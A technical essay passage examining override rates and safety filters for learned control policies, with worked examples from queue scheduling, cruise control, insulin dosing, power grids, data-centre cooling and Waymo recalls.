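Stolz and colleagues measure the override rate over the states that the system reaches with the shield switched on:

$$\text{override rate} = \mathbb{P}_{s \sim d}\big[\pi(s) \notin K(s)\big]$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the proposed action, $K(s)$ is the set of actions that the layer permits, and $d$ describes how often each state is visited when the policy and the layer run together. The layer therefore affects the override rate both by determining which proposals fail and by substituting actions that influence which states come next.

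The size of a correction is the distance between the proposed and the executed action. An average over all decisions can hide large corrections because most decisions are not corrected. In the cruise-control tests by Zhou and colleagues, where actions ranged from −1 to 1, a barrier filter with one model changed the action by 0.0177 on average. It intervened on only 8.11% of steps, so the average override changed the action by about 0.22.

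Override rates by cause are calculated separately for each rule. They can add up to more than the overall rate because one proposal can break two rules.

### One schedule, two override rates

The system with three queues, whose counters may not exceed 3, shows how little the rate has to say about results. Suppose one policy always proposes A, while another proposes the cycle A, A, B, C. Once the shield has acted for the first time, both systems repeat the same four states:

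| Counters of A, B, C | First policy proposes | Second policy proposes | Server runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | A | A | A |
| (0, 2, 1) | A | A | A |
| (0, 3, 2) | A | B | B |
| (1, 0, 3) | A | C | C |

The shield overrides the always-A policy in two of every four slots and never overrides the other policy, but the server runs the same schedule under both. That schedule is the best possible for A, because B and C each need a turn in every four consecutive slots, which leaves A at most half of them.

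Training inside the shield can produce either policy, because both earn the same return unless the training program penalises overrides. The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers only what the policy and filter achieve together. Whether the override rate is 50% or 0% may therefore depend only on whether the training program includes that penalty.

The override rate does partly indicate what would happen without the shield. The policy that always proposes A would break the limit within three slots of (2, 1, 0), and the other would never break it. But the rate is a poor guide to how much a policy depends on the shield. A third policy that repeats A, A, B, A would have an override rate of 25%, half that of the policy that always proposes A, yet without the shield it would also never give C a turn.

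### The same policy under different layers

If the override rate measured the gap between a policy and a requirement, it would stay the same when engineers replaced only the safety filter. Zhou and colleagues tested this on eleven trained controllers and one hand-written one, all fixed in advance. They ran each filter on the same 2,400 combinations of controller, starting state and traffic.

| Filter | Override rate | Average correction | Episodes that kept the required gap |
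|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.7% |
| Barrier, one model | 8.1% | 0.0177 | 74.4% |
| Several models, adaptive margin | 6.6% | 0.0183 | 94.3% |
| Barrier, eight models | 8.0% | 0.0179 | 99.0% |

The two barrier filters overrode the controllers almost equally often and by almost the same amount, yet their safety differed by 25 percentage points, so they must have differed in when they acted. The row without a filter is the most direct evidence about the controllers themselves. It shows that they collided in 904 of the 2,400 episodes, a high rate that would be hard to infer from an override rate of 8%.

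A very cautious safety layer can push the override rate to 100%. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested a policy that keeps small uncrewed aircraft apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. The filter checked each action against an assumed worst-case position error. With the largest assumed error, it changed every action, even when the real degradation was low. Neither the rate of near collisions nor the smallest distance between aircraft differed detectably from normal operation. The policy was the same at every setting, so the 100% override rate was due to the filter's setting.

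Two safety layers can also override at different rates when they share a fallback and a safety test. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares two designs that check whether a fallback could still take over. Model predictive shielding tests one plan, in which the policy acts for one more step and then the fallback takes over. Gatekeeper also tests plans that switch to the fallback later, and it accepts the proposal if any plan passes.

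Suppose a car must never stop on a level crossing and its fallback is full braking. Near the crossing, braking after one step might leave the car on the rails, while braking three seconds later would stop it safely on the far side. Model predictive shielding overrides the policy here and gatekeeper doesn't. The paper proves that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. But the theorem compares the two designs in the same state. Over a whole drive they may lead the car into different states, so the theorem does not prove that gatekeeper will make fewer overrides in total.

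The system can also change after the shield is designed. The shield of Stolz and colleagues requires the distance to an obstacle to be at least the braking distance. Suppose worn brakes double that distance from 10 to 20 metres. The old shield accepts a policy that starts braking at 15 metres, while a shield with the correct braking force intervenes at 20 metres. The outdated shield therefore overrides the policy less often, even though it is dangerous because it lets the policy brake too late to avoid the obstacle.

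Stolz and colleagues propose updating the shield whenever a model of the system changes, then checking measures such as the override rate and the share of goals reached against fixed thresholds. If the policy fails this check, engineers fine-tune or retrain it. This is a sensible use of the override rate, because the rate doesn't need to be as good a measure for comparing a policy with its own past as for comparing the policy with a requirement. If the rate jumps after an update, engineers can infer that the policy and shield no longer fit each other, but they still have to find out which to change.

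### Which rule caused the override

In Mguni and colleagues' simulated insulin task, the safety layer enforced the intervention budget and separate glucose rules against giving too much insulin. The best controller first chose which type of insulin to give, if any, and then the dose. A "flat" controller chose both doses at once. The table gives averages over five training runs, sorted by total override rate.

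| Controller | All overrides | Budget rules | Glucose rules | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses type, then dose | 0.812 | 0.137 | 0.675 | 90.9% |
| Flat | 0.748 | 0.506 | 0.463 | 64.7% |
| Keeps each choice for 15 minutes | 0.701 | 0.327 | 0.454 | 69.5% |
| PPO | 0.565 | 0.553 | 0.013 | 12.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.001 | 11.9% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 11.1% |

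The controllers that were overridden most often generally managed glucose best. The last controller in the table failed by giving too little insulin, which the safety layer had no rule against. A low override rate can therefore mean that a policy fails in a way the layer does not check.

Even when overrides are split by cause, a low rate for one cause may not show that the controller learned to abstain. The best controller had a low rate for the budget rules, and Mguni and colleagues conclude that it had "learned when not to act". But it gave insulin on 40 of 288 steps, or 13.9%, and the layer blocked insulin on another 81.2%. If each of those blocks stopped a proposed dose, the controller proposed insulin on about 95% of steps, and most of the steps without insulin were due to the layer.

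The meaning of the budget rate is also less clear than its name suggests. In the paper's description of the layer, the budget rule replaces a proposal that would exceed the remaining budget. For a walking-robot task, however, a table caption describes the rate as the fraction of the episode spent with the budget exhausted. An agent that acted on 50 of 1,000 steps in that task had a rate of 0.950, so all 950 remaining steps counted. On that definition, a policy can lower its rate by using the budget more slowly, even if it would still exceed the budget later if allowed.

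In the one insulin run that Mguni and colleagues plot hour by hour, the best controller's budget ran out after 18.8 hours and the flat controller's after 20.9. The flat controller therefore spent less of the day with no budget left (13% against 22%), although its average budget rate was almost four times as high (0.506 against 0.137). The separate limit on fast-acting insulin probably explains most of the difference in rates. The flat controller used all 12 permitted fast-acting doses in every training run, and proposing another would break that limit. The best controller used none, so the limit never applied to it. If this explanation is right, the difference in rates mostly reflects which insulin each controller chose.

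The best controller's high glucose rate also has a specific cause. The layer capped active insulin, and in the plotted run the controller held the level just below that cap for nineteen hours. It kept proposing more, and the layer let a dose through whenever there was room. Mguni and colleagues say the controller reaches the cap by design and does not need it to prevent overdoses. Their ablations removed other parts of the system but kept the shield, so they do not show whether the controller would dose sensibly without the cap or overdose the virtual patient.

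### Line outages on a power grid

Malik's experiments seem to support the claim better. The controllers operated a small simulated power grid for up to 200 steps, during which the experiment forced a transmission line out of service. A shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and rejected it if any line would exceed its limit, a load of 1. The shield then did nothing or took another conservative action. The table gives averages over 20 episodes.

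| Controller | Steps survived | Peak load | Overrides per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy without a shield | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| Flat policy with a shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with a shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The hierarchical policy chose among abstract actions, while the flat policy chose individual changes to the grid. The shield overrode the flat policy on about 15% of steps and the hierarchical policy on about 0.1%. In this comparison, at least, the policy with fewer overrides also survived longer and stayed further from the limit.

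Even with the shield, the average peak load under the flat policy was 1.14, above the shield's required limit of 1. A lost line can push others over their limits before the policy does anything. If no available action brings the load back below 1 within one step, the shield has to reject every proposal. Some of the 23.6 overrides may therefore have occurred because the grid was already overloaded, and the count does not separate these from overrides of bad proposals in a grid within its limits.

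The hierarchical policy may also have a low override count because, as Malik notes, it selects from a predefined set of safe actions. Removing unsafe actions in advance reduces overrides, as a mask would, without the policy learning anything about safety.

Results on a much larger grid, which none of the policies had trained on, fit the claim poorly. All four versions survived the full 200 steps, including the flat policy without a shield, whose average peak load was only 0.88. The hierarchical policy with a shield had nearly the same peak, 0.87. The shield overrode it 12.4 times per episode, about fifty times as often as on the small grid, with no loss of survival and almost no change in peak load.

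The manuscript is also unfinished in places. It contains a note that two figures still need replacing, sets the shield's threshold at 1.0 in one passage and 0.98 in another, and gives both 10.0 and 12.4 overrides for what seems to be the same test. Small errors would not explain the gap between 23.6 and 0.25, but this is one result on one small grid, and the two policies differed in their available actions as well as their training.

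### Needed and needless overrides

An override was needed if the proposed action really was unsafe. Let $u$ be the share of proposals that are unsafe, $d$ the share of unsafe proposals that the layer rejects, and $f$ the share of safe proposals that it also rejects. The override rate is then

$$R = u\,d + (1-u)\,f$$

Suppose 0.1% of proposals are unsafe and the layer rejects all of them, together with 2% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it rejects 100 unsafe and 1,998 safe ones, so fewer than 5% of the overrides are needed.

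If training made the policy ten times safer, the layer would reject 10 unsafe proposals and about 2,000 safe ones, and the override rate would fall only from 2.10% to 2.01%. An engineer watching the rate would probably miss this improvement, or a relapse of the same size. Subtracting the needless overrides helps only if $f$ is known very precisely. An engineer who believed $f$ was 1.9% instead of 2% would estimate the original share of unsafe proposals at 0.2%, twice its true value.

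Under the same formula, the usual reading is exactly right for a perfect filter ($d = 1$ and $f = 0$), because the override rate then equals the share of unsafe proposals in the states the system visits. It is also roughly right when unsafe proposals are common and the filter is accurate.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured $f$ directly in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A simulated ball had to roll through a U-shaped maze to a goal without touching the walls or a block that changed position between episodes. The simulator could test what each action would have led to, so every action could be correctly labeled safe or unsafe. In the data, 16.8% of the random actions were unsafe. Instead of the simulator's state, the filters used a latent, which is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computed from camera images and the ball's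 position and speed.

Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it accepted about 2% of unsafe actions, then measured how many safe ones it refused. The last two columns follow from these figures and the 16.8%.

| Source of the filter's input | Safe actions refused | Override rate | Overrides that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own encoder | 30.2% | 42% | 40% |
| A similar encoder, also trained on safety labels | 31.8% | 43% | 38% |
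| A separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 16.1% | 30% | 55% |

Every filter was tested on the same random actions, so the differences in override rate come entirely from the filters. A filter's threshold affects the rate even more. With the planner's encoder, a filter that accepts only 0.2% of unsafe actions would override 72% of all actions, and one that accepts 20% of unsafe actions would override 17%. The 17% almost exactly matches the true share of unsafe actions, but only because the filter happens to miss about as many unsafe actions as it refuses safe ones.

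The filters refused so many safe actions partly because their input left out the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes in which the ball, goal and action were identical, but the block's position made the action unsafe in only one. The filter on the planner's encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. In 484 pairs it refused both actions, so one of the two overrides in each pair was unnecessary. In the other 116 it accepted both, including the unsafe one.

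They also prove a minimum for this kind of conservatism. It applies to a filter that groups all combinations of latent and action into cells of similar ones and makes one decision per cell. To accept no unsafe action in the data, the filter must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions there. It must therefore refuse at least the share of safe actions that fall in such cells. With 100 groups of latents and nine of actions, this minimum was 96–97% for the planner's encoder and 44–46% for the separate one. The minimum falls with finer cells, and a trained filter can make distinctions within a cell, so these figures help compare encoders but do not predict a filter's actual refusals.

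Mootz and colleagues let one planner drive the ball with each filter. With the planner's encoder, the filter braked at least once in 79% of the episodes whose goal was reachable, and the ball reached the goal in 39%. With the separate encoder, the filter braked in 57% of these episodes and the ball reached the goal in 72%. The planner also reached 72% of goals without a filter, but it then hit a wall or the block in 48% of all episodes. The planner was unsafe, so many of the overrides were needed. Even so, someone judging the planner only by how often the filter braked would have reached quite different conclusions depending on the filter.

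### What a run without overrides shows

A count of zero leaves some uncertainty even with a perfect layer. If the true override rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no override in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a shield never overrides the policy in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the override rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After 100 trials without an override, the true rate could still be about 3%.

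A small test can easily miss a problem. Five policies from Corsi and colleagues passed 100 trials but turned out to have collision rates of 0.21–0.62%. At those rates, a policy has a 54–81% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so each was likely to pass even though it was unsafe.

The bound requires independent trials, and consecutive decisions are rarely independent. A scheduler may make a million decisions in a quiet week and then trigger hundreds of overrides during one surge in traffic. If overrides cluster like this, it makes more sense to treat each day as a trial than each decision. After thirty days without an override, the share of days with one could still be as high as about 10%. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it can't cover a kind of surge that hasn't happened yet.

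Zero overrides can also mean that the layer is disconnected or its limits are too loose to matter. Engineers can check for this by sending known unsafe proposals to the layer, without passing its output to the real system.

### How much performance overrides cost

A low override rate might at least guarantee that the layer costs little performance. Tomashevskiy gives a theorem to this effect. Let $\eta$ be the largest probability of an override at any step and $\Delta_r$ the most that an override can change the reward in its own step. The value of the policy with the layer then differs from its value without the layer by at most

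$$\frac{\eta\,\Delta_r}{1-\gamma}$$

With an override probability of 1%, a reward change of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the loss in value is 1. A policy that earns 1 per step has a value of 100, so the layer would reduce its value by at most 1%.

The proof compares the rewards of the proposed and executed actions in the same state, then adds up the differences over the steps with an override. This is correct only if an override has no effect on later states, as when a program makes a series of unrelated choices.

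Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, and a faulty sensor gives it a 1% chance of a needless override at each step. The override switches the machine off until an operator resets it, and nobody does. The reward in that step falls by 1, so Tomashevskiy's bound is still 1. But the machine earns nothing afterwards. Its value with the layer is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.99^{t+1} = \frac{0.99}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50$$

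The layer costs about half of the machine's performance, or fifty times the bound.

A correct bound replaces $\Delta_r$ with $\Delta_Q$, the most that a single override can change the total of present and future rewards if the layer is switched off afterwards. The proof introduces the layer one step at a time:

1. Let $V_k$ be the value if the layer works for the first $k$ steps and is then switched off. $V_0$ is the value without a layer, and $V_k$ approaches the value with a permanent layer as $k$ grows.
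2. $V_k$ and $V_{k+1}$ differ only if an override occurs at step $k$. The probability of this is at most $\eta$, and the override changes the remaining total by at most $\Delta_Q$, discounted by $\gamma^k$.
3. Adding these differences over all steps gives a total of at most $\eta\,\Delta_Q/(1-\gamma)$.

A single override can reduce the machine's performance by 100, so the corrected bound is also 100. This bound holds but is of no practical use here, since the machine has only 100 to lose. To get a useful bound, an engineer has to know how long the effects of an override last. If each override only delayed the machine by five steps, $\Delta_Q$ would be about 5 and the corrected bound would be about 5% of performance.

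Lasting effects are normal in the driving tasks that Tomashevskiy used, because braking changes the car's later position. They are also the reason for having a safety layer, since the benefit of preventing a crash is everything the car can still do afterwards. The theorem limits improvements as well as losses, so if it applied to these tasks, preventing a crash could improve the result only by the change in reward at the moment of braking.

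### What to log

An override log is much more useful if it records what the policy proposed and why the safety layer rejected it, rather than just the number of overrides.

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Every decision, including those without an override | Gives a rate instead of a count and shows whether overrides cluster |
| Proposed and executed action | Gives the size of each correction |
| State, time and remaining budget | Allows engineers to replay the decision |
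| Every rule that the proposal broke, and by how much | Gives rates by cause and shows where they overlap |
| Whether any permitted action existed | Separates bad proposals from states in which every action fails |
| Whether the solver failed or ran out of time | Separates bad proposals from faults in the layer |
| Versions of the policy, the layer and its model | Links a change in the rate to a change in the system |

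Log entries for overrides don't show which overrides were needed. Engineers can estimate how many of the rejected proposals were unsafe by executing a random sample of them in a simulator. They should also simulate a sample of accepted proposals, because the safety layer may have missed unsafe ones, which a log of overrides doesn't include. Both estimates depend on the simulator's accuracy, and a simulator that uses the same model as the safety layer will repeat the layer's mistakes.

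Zhou and colleagues first recorded how often a filter resorted to maximum braking, but not whether it did so because it had found no acceptable action or because its result had failed a final check. They had to repeat the evaluation with more detailed logging, which was possible because the simulator could reproduce every action and trajectory exactly. An operator on a real road can't rerun the traffic to recover a cause missing from the log.

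## What the kind of rule reveals about the policy

An override log shows how a policy behaves once the layer is running. The rules are available earlier and may point to the policy's weaknesses, because designers write rules where they expect trouble. The table lists the weakness that each of five common kinds of rule may indicate.

| Rule | Fault it suggests | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the output | Poor extrapolation | The network may output extreme values for inputs unlike its training data |
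| Limit on the rate of change | Erratic successive actions | The policy may choose each action without regard to the last |
| Maximum waiting time | An objective that averages over users | A good average can hide a few very long waits |
| Fallback on unfamiliar input | Thin training data | The policy has seen too few similar cases |
| Narrowed operating range | General uncertainty | The designers don't know where the policy will fail |

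A rule is good evidence of a fault only if designers would rarely add it to a policy without that fault. Finding the rule multiplies the odds of a fault by

$$\frac{P(\text{rule} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{rule} \mid \text{no fault})}$$

Frequent starts wear out any chiller, so suppose engineers limit how often it may start and stop in 90% of plants with an erratic policy and 80% of plants with a steady one. If a policy seemed equally likely to be erratic or steady, finding the limit would raise the probability that it is erratic only from 50% to 53%. If only 5% of plants with a steady policy had the limit, the probability would rise to 95%.

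### Google's cooling controller

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a controller that ran the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the results of different actions, and chose the actions that would use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. An earlier version had only recommended actions to the operators.

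The table lists eight safety mechanisms. The last column gives a judgment on whether engineers would still want each one if the controller were a hand-written program.

| Mechanism | Problem it addresses | Useful for a hand-written controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding actions with uncertain predictions | Unreliable predictions | Only if it used a predictive model |
| Checking actions in the cloud and again on site | Bad actions or corrupted instructions | Yes |
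| Continuous monitoring for violations | Bad actions or faulty equipment | Yes |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | Any cause of a violation | Yes |
| Smooth transfer during a switch | Sudden changes in the plant | Yes |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost connection | Yes, if it ran remotely |
| Existing rules and heuristics as a backup | Loss of the new controller | Yes |
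| Human override | Problems that the automatic checks miss | Yes |

Of the eight mechanisms, only the uncertainty estimate assumes a weakness in the model, which is that it predicts the effects of some actions less reliably than others. The other seven would suit any new controller that runs remotely and replaces a working one. Saxena and colleagues likewise note that their guardrails on an operating system's behaviour could apply to hand-written policies.

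Gamble and Gao also kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings for safety and reliability, and expected to widen the range as the technology matured. Limits set by the equipment would not change as the software improved, so the narrow range probably reflected limited confidence in the new system. That fits the last line of the mapping, but limited confidence does not imply a known fault. Overheating a data centre can cost far more than a little extra cooling, so a careful operator might start any untested controller in a narrow range.

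The controller still improved under the restriction. Its efficiency gain over the old system grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more data. But a controller confined to a narrow range collects no new data outside it, so its predictions there may stay unreliable however long it runs. A narrow range suggests that data is missing outside it, but the range can also be part of the reason the data is missing.

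### Cooling plants and schedulers

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the design for a university campus and a commercial complex. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes these live experiments. Gamble and Gao's post never mentions reinforcement learning, but Luo and colleagues describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to their own. In three-month tests, the learned controller and a hand-written one took turns running each plant, usually on alternate days. The learned controller used 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites.

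The paper doesn't report whether Google ever widened the range in its data centres, but it gives enough detail to test other parts of the mapping.

One constraint kept each chiller's temperature setting between 40 and 52°F. According to the mapping, such a bound suggests poor extrapolation. The networks did extrapolate poorly, but the bound could not correct this because the fault affected choices well inside the permitted range. The hand-written controller had kept many settings constant, so its records contained little information about what happened when they changed. Networks trained on those records often ignored the proposed action and predicted from the sensor readings alone.

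Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one action at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They fixed it partly by choosing the model's inputs more carefully. They also trained only on data from the learned controller, although the old controller had supplied about ten times as much.

A tighter bound could have blocked a good action. The water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but one chiller's sensor read 2 degrees higher than the sensor in the pipe. The learned controller correctly set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F. If an engineer had also capped the chiller's setting at 45°F, the controller could not have done this.

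The plants also limited chillers to turning on and off no more than once every two hours. Nothing in the paper suggests that the policy was erratic, and Alshiekh and colleagues' shield put a similar limit on a hot-water valve simply to reduce wear. The rule did expose another weakness, the policy's short horizon. Before turning off a chiller, the controller had to predict whether the others could meet demand for two hours, while its other decisions required looking only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. To make learning easier, Luo and colleagues let a hand-written heuristic choose the number of chillers. Their use of the heuristic is better evidence of the short horizon than the rate limit, which would make sense for any controller.

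The mapping does better with unfamiliar inputs. The learned controller used ten networks that started training from different random values, and it treated their disagreement as uncertainty. If $\mu$ is their average prediction of the highest water temperature, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their predictions and $u$ the limit, an action passed only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.4°F, the action passes if $\sigma$ is 0.3 and fails if it is 1.0. More data about similar actions usually brings the networks' predictions closer together, so the safety margin shrinks without anyone editing the rule. A large margin is therefore fairly direct evidence of sparse data, while a small margin is weaker evidence of a good model because all ten networks can make the same mistake.

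The fallback is harder to interpret because it had several possible causes. Control returned to the hand-written controller if the learned one broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action. A missing action could come from a bug or from constraints that contradicted each other, in which case the fault was in the rules. Staff could also switch off the learned controller if its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

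Aegis, the Linux scheduler that protects security logs, supports the mapping for waiting times. Its reward measures lost events and idle processor time but not how long each task waits, so training does not directly penalize long waits. The fixed waiting times that guarantee each queue a turn help fill this gap. However, an engineer could find this gap with more certainty by reading the reward. The Linux watchdog also limits waits, but it covers every custom scheduler, so an engineer can't use it to infer a particular scheduler's objective.

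### Rules added after driving incidents

Dates can show whether a rule responded to a failure. Waymo's recalls provide dates because manufacturers must give a chronology to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The causes in these reports are Waymo's own account. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on construction zones, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooding, and on KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, on the events of November.

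| Date in 2026 | Incident | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 20 April | An empty car detected flood water on a 40 mph road but only slowed down | The same day, Waymo excluded more times and places with a high flood risk |
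| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day |
| November | Three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to pass a police traffic break | California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November |

These restrictions followed particular failures, some within a day, so they are much better evidence of faults than the limits on a cooling plant are. But they don't always indicate general uncertainty. After the flood, Waymo knew that the car had slowed when it should have stopped, and it narrowed the operating range while it developed a permanent fix. But after the May incidents, it restricted freeway driving until it could identify the causes.

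The form of a new rule can also suggest the wrong fault. According to the report on the construction-zone recall, the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Part of the remedy makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone. Someone who saw only this rule might conclude that the cars drove too fast near roadworks.

In an earlier case, a previously harmless rule caused problems after other software changed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, when cars had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated them as blocking the bus, and they drove on while its lights were flashing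 or its stop arm was out.

Waymo linked this behaviour to 12 citations and no collisions. In November 2025, it updated the cars to prioritise staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. The features existed before and after the August release, so their presence could not have revealed the new fault.

None of the three recall reports mentions the separate layer that validates trajectories on board. In Waymo's description of its model, the component that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, which suggests one way an error might get past that layer. If the component fails to recognise a construction zone, the trajectory and the check may both be wrong as a result, and a correct rule against entering closed lanes would not trigger.

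### Other reasons for a rule

Many driving rules come from the law. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, bases its fixed rules, or "invariants", on traffic laws that every driver must follow. A rule against running red lights is therefore not evidence that Aurora's planner tends to run them.

The decision to enforce a rule outside the learned model is more informative, because it suggests the designers don't want to rely on training alone. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't undo the consequences of an error by refreshing. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes independent safety checks alongside the company's Alpamayo driving model. These designs reflect doubts about learned drivers in general, but they don't show which mistakes a particular one makes.

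Some planners also need checks because of how they search. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a planner that proposes a broad set of behaviours and then ranks them. A broad set will usually include some bad options, so a rule that removes them doesn't mean the planner would have chosen them.

Other legal rules depend on information that no policy could learn from past driving. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can order a company's driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Even a perfect policy would need this rule, because the car's sensors can't detect a fire several streets away. A company that disobeys may have its permit restricted or suspended. Such penalties give a company reason to forbid borderline manoeuvres even if its policy handles them well.

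A newly written rule can also express an old requirement. The cooling plants had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Luo and colleagues wrote them specifically for the learned controller, working with the facility managers and Trane, the company that supplied the building controls. The managers could easily tell when a situation was unacceptable but had never had to state their requirements so precisely, so many of the requirements probably predated the written constraints.

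Finally, people may hold a learned policy to a stricter standard than the system it replaces. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge this for operating systems. One of their example rules sets a 50-millisecond limit on handling a page fault, which occurs when a program needs memory that isn't ready. Current hand-written kernels can take hundreds of milliseconds.

It is less clear whether regulators hold Waymo to a stricter standard than human drivers. California barred its cars from freeways despite Waymo's reported more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure covers all its driving, while the order concerns people working in closed lanes. Waymo's cars also share software, so one fault can affect thousands of them, unlike a human driver's misjudgement. Seven of the cars entered construction lanes on a single day in May. Before the school-bus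 recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't give those rates, so we can't tell from it whether Waymo applied a stricter standard to its own cars.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Four tests could help distinguish a rule that compensates for a fault in the policy from one that any controller would need.

| Test | Expected result if the policy is at fault | Expected result if any controller needs the rule |
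|---|---|---|
| Apply the same layer to the old controller | It rarely triggers the rule | It triggers the rule about as often |
| Compare the rules before and after retraining | Designers loosen the rule as the policy improves | The rule stays the same |
| Date the rule against incidents | The rule follows a failure of the policy | The rule predates the policy or follows a change in law or equipment |
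| Relax one rule in simulation | The failures it was meant to prevent become more common | A policy that already meets the requirement changes little |

Luo and colleagues partly carried out the first test. The hand-written controller broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the learned one. Several times, it also took actions that the learned controller would have chosen if its constraints had not forbidden them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax those constraints, which had evidently been too strict.

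The learned controller had a filter that rejected actions likely to break the limits, and the hand-written one did not, so this comparison doesn't show that the two controllers were equally safe on their own. Without the filter, the learned controller might have broken the limits far more often. A fairer test would also run the learned controller without its filter, which is difficult in an occupied building but easy in a simulator.

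Zhang and colleagues tested autoscalers without a safety layer. The hand-written rule broke the limits more often than the learned policy on random bursts, but less often on the training load. This suggests that a layer enforcing those limits would have made the hand-written rule look worse on random bursts and the learned policy look worse on the training load.

There is less evidence on retraining. Google's plan to widen the operating range fits the idea that designers loosen rules as a policy improves, but neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report whether Google carried it out. In the commercial plants, the networks retrained daily, which also updated the uncertainty margins. The written constraints changed for other reasons, such as engineers finding that they conflicted or were too strict.

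Waymo's recall reports date restrictions most clearly and link several of them to driving failures. Luo and colleagues wrote a long list of constraints for the commercial cooling plants before the live experiments began, so failures during those experiments can't explain the original list. Gamble and Gao don't date the individual safety mechanisms in Google's data centres or link them to incidents.

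Relaxing one rule at a time would be the most direct test. It should measure actual harm as well as violations of the old limit, because a policy may exceed that limit safely. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, and they could not measure the effect of individual design choices in live tests because weather and demand kept changing. Waymo has a detailed simulator, but neither its technical posts nor its recall reports describe such a test. In a simpler example, Huang and Ontañón removed the action mask from their game-playing policy, which lowered its returns.

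Waymo's return to freeways was an unplanned version of this test. According to NHTSA, Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. By 11 November, three cars had entered another construction closure, so the update had not eliminated the kind of failure that the earlier restriction guarded against. It may still have made such failures rarer, but checking this would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after the update. The November failures may also have had a different cause.

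KQED reports that California will keep its freeway restriction until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Days later, Waymo filed a new recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes. It was still developing the remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.
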